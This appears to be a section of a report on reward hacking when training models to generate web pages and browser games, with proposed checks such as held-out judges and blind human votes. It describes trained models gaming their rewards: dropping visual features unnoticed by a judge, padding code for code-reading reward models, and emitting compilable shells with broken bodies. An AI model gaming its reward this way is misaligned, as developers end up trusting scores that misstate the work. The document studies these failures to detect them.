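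Researchers have observed some of these effects. The clearest visual case is the image generators that drifted towards dark or oversaturated pictures, because anyone can see the fault. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the closest case for interactive pages in *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model, mainly on requests for browser games. An agent played each game, and a VLM judge scored the game's looks and behaviour at every step, then gave an overall score.

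| Training reward | Games: looks | Games: function | Websites: tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 81.5 | 56.1 | 48.8% |
| Judge's score alone | 71.3 | 60.5 | 52.2% |
| Judge's score, with the model's own earlier pages as a visual reference | 82.7 | 57.3 | 55.5% |
| Judge's score, with GPT-5.5's pages as a visual reference | 82.3 | 58.2 | 56.8% |

When the judge's score was the only reward, the games worked better but scored ten points lower on appearance. According to the researchers, the model had simplified the visuals and left out features, and the judge didn't detect this as long as the interactions worked. Scores on the website tests improved steadily, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the decline in the games' appearance.

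The remedy was a second visual comparison, in which a judge compares the best screenshot of each new game with a reference screenshot and subtracts up to 100 points if the new one is clearly worse. An equal or better design loses nothing, so the model has no incentive to copy the reference. Even the untrained model's own pages worked as references at first, although several measures declined later in training. The gains lasted when GPT-5.5's pages were the references. All these results come from automated evaluators, so people might judge a ten-point drop differently.

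Chi and colleagues found a counterpart in website code to the preference for longer answers. They trained two versions of a website generator, one with a reward model that read only the code and the other with a reward model that saw only recordings of an agent using the site. Each version scored best on the reward model it was trained with. The version trained with the recording-based reward model wrote 35.7% less code, and 88.5% of its sites built successfully, compared with 81.3% for the other version. Reward models that read code are known to give longer code higher scores, so the other version probably wrote some of its extra code because it raised the score.

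Program checks alone don't solve the problem. In *BoT-GRPO*, a model rewarded only for passing a compiler and a style checker learned to write a valid outline with a broken body. About 74% of its apps compiled, but those with a broken body showed a blank page. Adding a judge that read the code made quality improve again.

There seems to be no published case of a screenshot judge's scores for websites continuing to rise while blind human votes fell. Human comparisons broadly favoured WebGen-R1, ReLook and AesCoder, but they were made only after training had finished. The training runs may also have been too short for the scores and votes to diverge. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the misleading outputs increased sharply only after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps, and WebGen-R1 trained for 400.

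### Checks during training

The cheapest check is a held-out judge, which scores pages from each checkpoint (a saved version of the model) but never supplies a reward. If the training judge's scores rise while the held-out judge's stay flat or fall, the model is probably exploiting something specific to the training judge. The held-out judge should come from another model family, use a different prompt and, if possible, see different evidence. If the training judge sees only screenshots, for example, a judge that tries a page's order form is a more useful check than another judge of screenshots.

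Rising scores from both judges are weaker evidence that the designs improved, because both judges may give high scores to purple gradients. The reference judge that was misled in the reasoning experiments had also produced the labels for the training judges, so it wasn't very independent of them. The public benchmark's judge, a different one from the same company, was also misled.

**Blind human votes** are the best protection against errors that judges share. A developer can generate pages for the same new briefs with several checkpoints, show them to people unlabeled and in random order, and ask which they prefer. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can miss a decline, since a model may improve for 200 steps, get worse for the next 200 and still finish ahead of where it started. Voters should also be able to use the pages, as every voter in Chi's data had done for at least a minute.

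If people truly prefer the later checkpoint 55% of the time, a developer needs about 800 independent votes for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Votes on the same brief aren't fully independent, so 800 votes on 200 briefs give more information than 800 votes on ten. For comparison, Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) collected 4,311 blind votes from 68 professional designers, on 33 client briefs, to rank 17 entrants. A developer needs fewer votes if it tests only a few checkpoints, chosen where the judges begin to disagree or the style changes abruptly.

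**Repeated scoring of a fixed set** shows whether the judge has changed. The developer saves screenshots of some pages before training and has the judge score them at regular intervals. If the scores change, the provider may have updated the model or somebody may have altered the prompt. Sunkavalli estimated that rescoring 20 essays would detect four of the five version changes in the audit at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, would take about 100 essays. With a judge as steady as PixelBench's, 20 pages should reveal an average shift of about 2 points out of 100 if the shift is similar on every page.

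A judge that favors purple gradients would pass this test every time. The developer can look for this kind of error by adding pairs of pages that differ in one feature, such as the same bakery page with a purple gradient and with a plain background. If the judge scores the gradient version 15 points higher and people have no preference, those 15 points are a direct measure of the bias. Features that become more common during training are good candidates for new pairs.

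**Measures of diversity** help find those features. A script can record the fonts, colours, number of sections and layout of every page, then compare them across unrelated briefs. If the share of pages with a purple gradient rises from 10% to 90%, for law firms as well as bakeries, the reward is probably responsible. Contra Labs keeps a list of "AI slop" patterns, which a developer could count in the same way. The change might be a real improvement, so people would still need to judge it. Variety can also be superficial, as when a model changes the colours for every client but keeps the same three cards under the same large heading.

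If any of these checks becomes part of the reward, a new check should replace it. Once the held-out judge or the list of patterns is in the reward, the model can learn to exploit it too, so it is no longer an independent test.

### Whose taste the reward should represent

Designers disagree enough that the choice of raters matters when checking a reward against people. Even in *PixelBench*, where all ten raters had professional backgrounds, two raters agreed with each other less (an average tau of 0.459) than the typical rater agreed with the average of the rest (0.578). A judge within the raters' range is therefore comparable to one more professional with particular tastes, and using it as the only reward would apply those tastes to every page.

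Written criteria can make people agree more. In *WebDevJudge*, agreement between experts rose from 65% to 92%, including ties, when they had a detailed list of requirements for each request. But the list raises agreement partly by deciding in advance what counts. Two people who both check whether a menu opens will agree about the menu but may still disagree about which page they prefer.

Averaging everyone's ratings can favour a design that is nobody's first choice. Suppose half of the bakery's customers rate a sparse page 9 and a busy page 5, and the other half do the opposite. Both pages average 7. A bland page that everyone rates 7.2 would get the highest reward, so a model trained on that average would learn to make bland pages.

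A better approach is to state the audience in the brief and judge the page for that audience. All the rollouts in a group are then judged by the same standard, and the model can learn that a playful children's bakery and an austere patisserie need different pages. This requires ratings from each audience, or at least enough of them to check that the judge can represent that audience. For a tool with a single user, that person's choices may be enough, as in the watercolour experiment, which openly aimed at one engineer's taste.

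Different people can also have authority over different aspects of the page. Customers are the best judges of whether they can find the order form, the owner decides whether the page suits the shop, and designers may notice problems with typography that the others feel but can't name. Readability shouldn't depend on a vote, because if one customer in twenty can't read pale grey lettering, the average rating will barely change. A minimum contrast works better as a condition that every page must meet before anyone's taste is considered.
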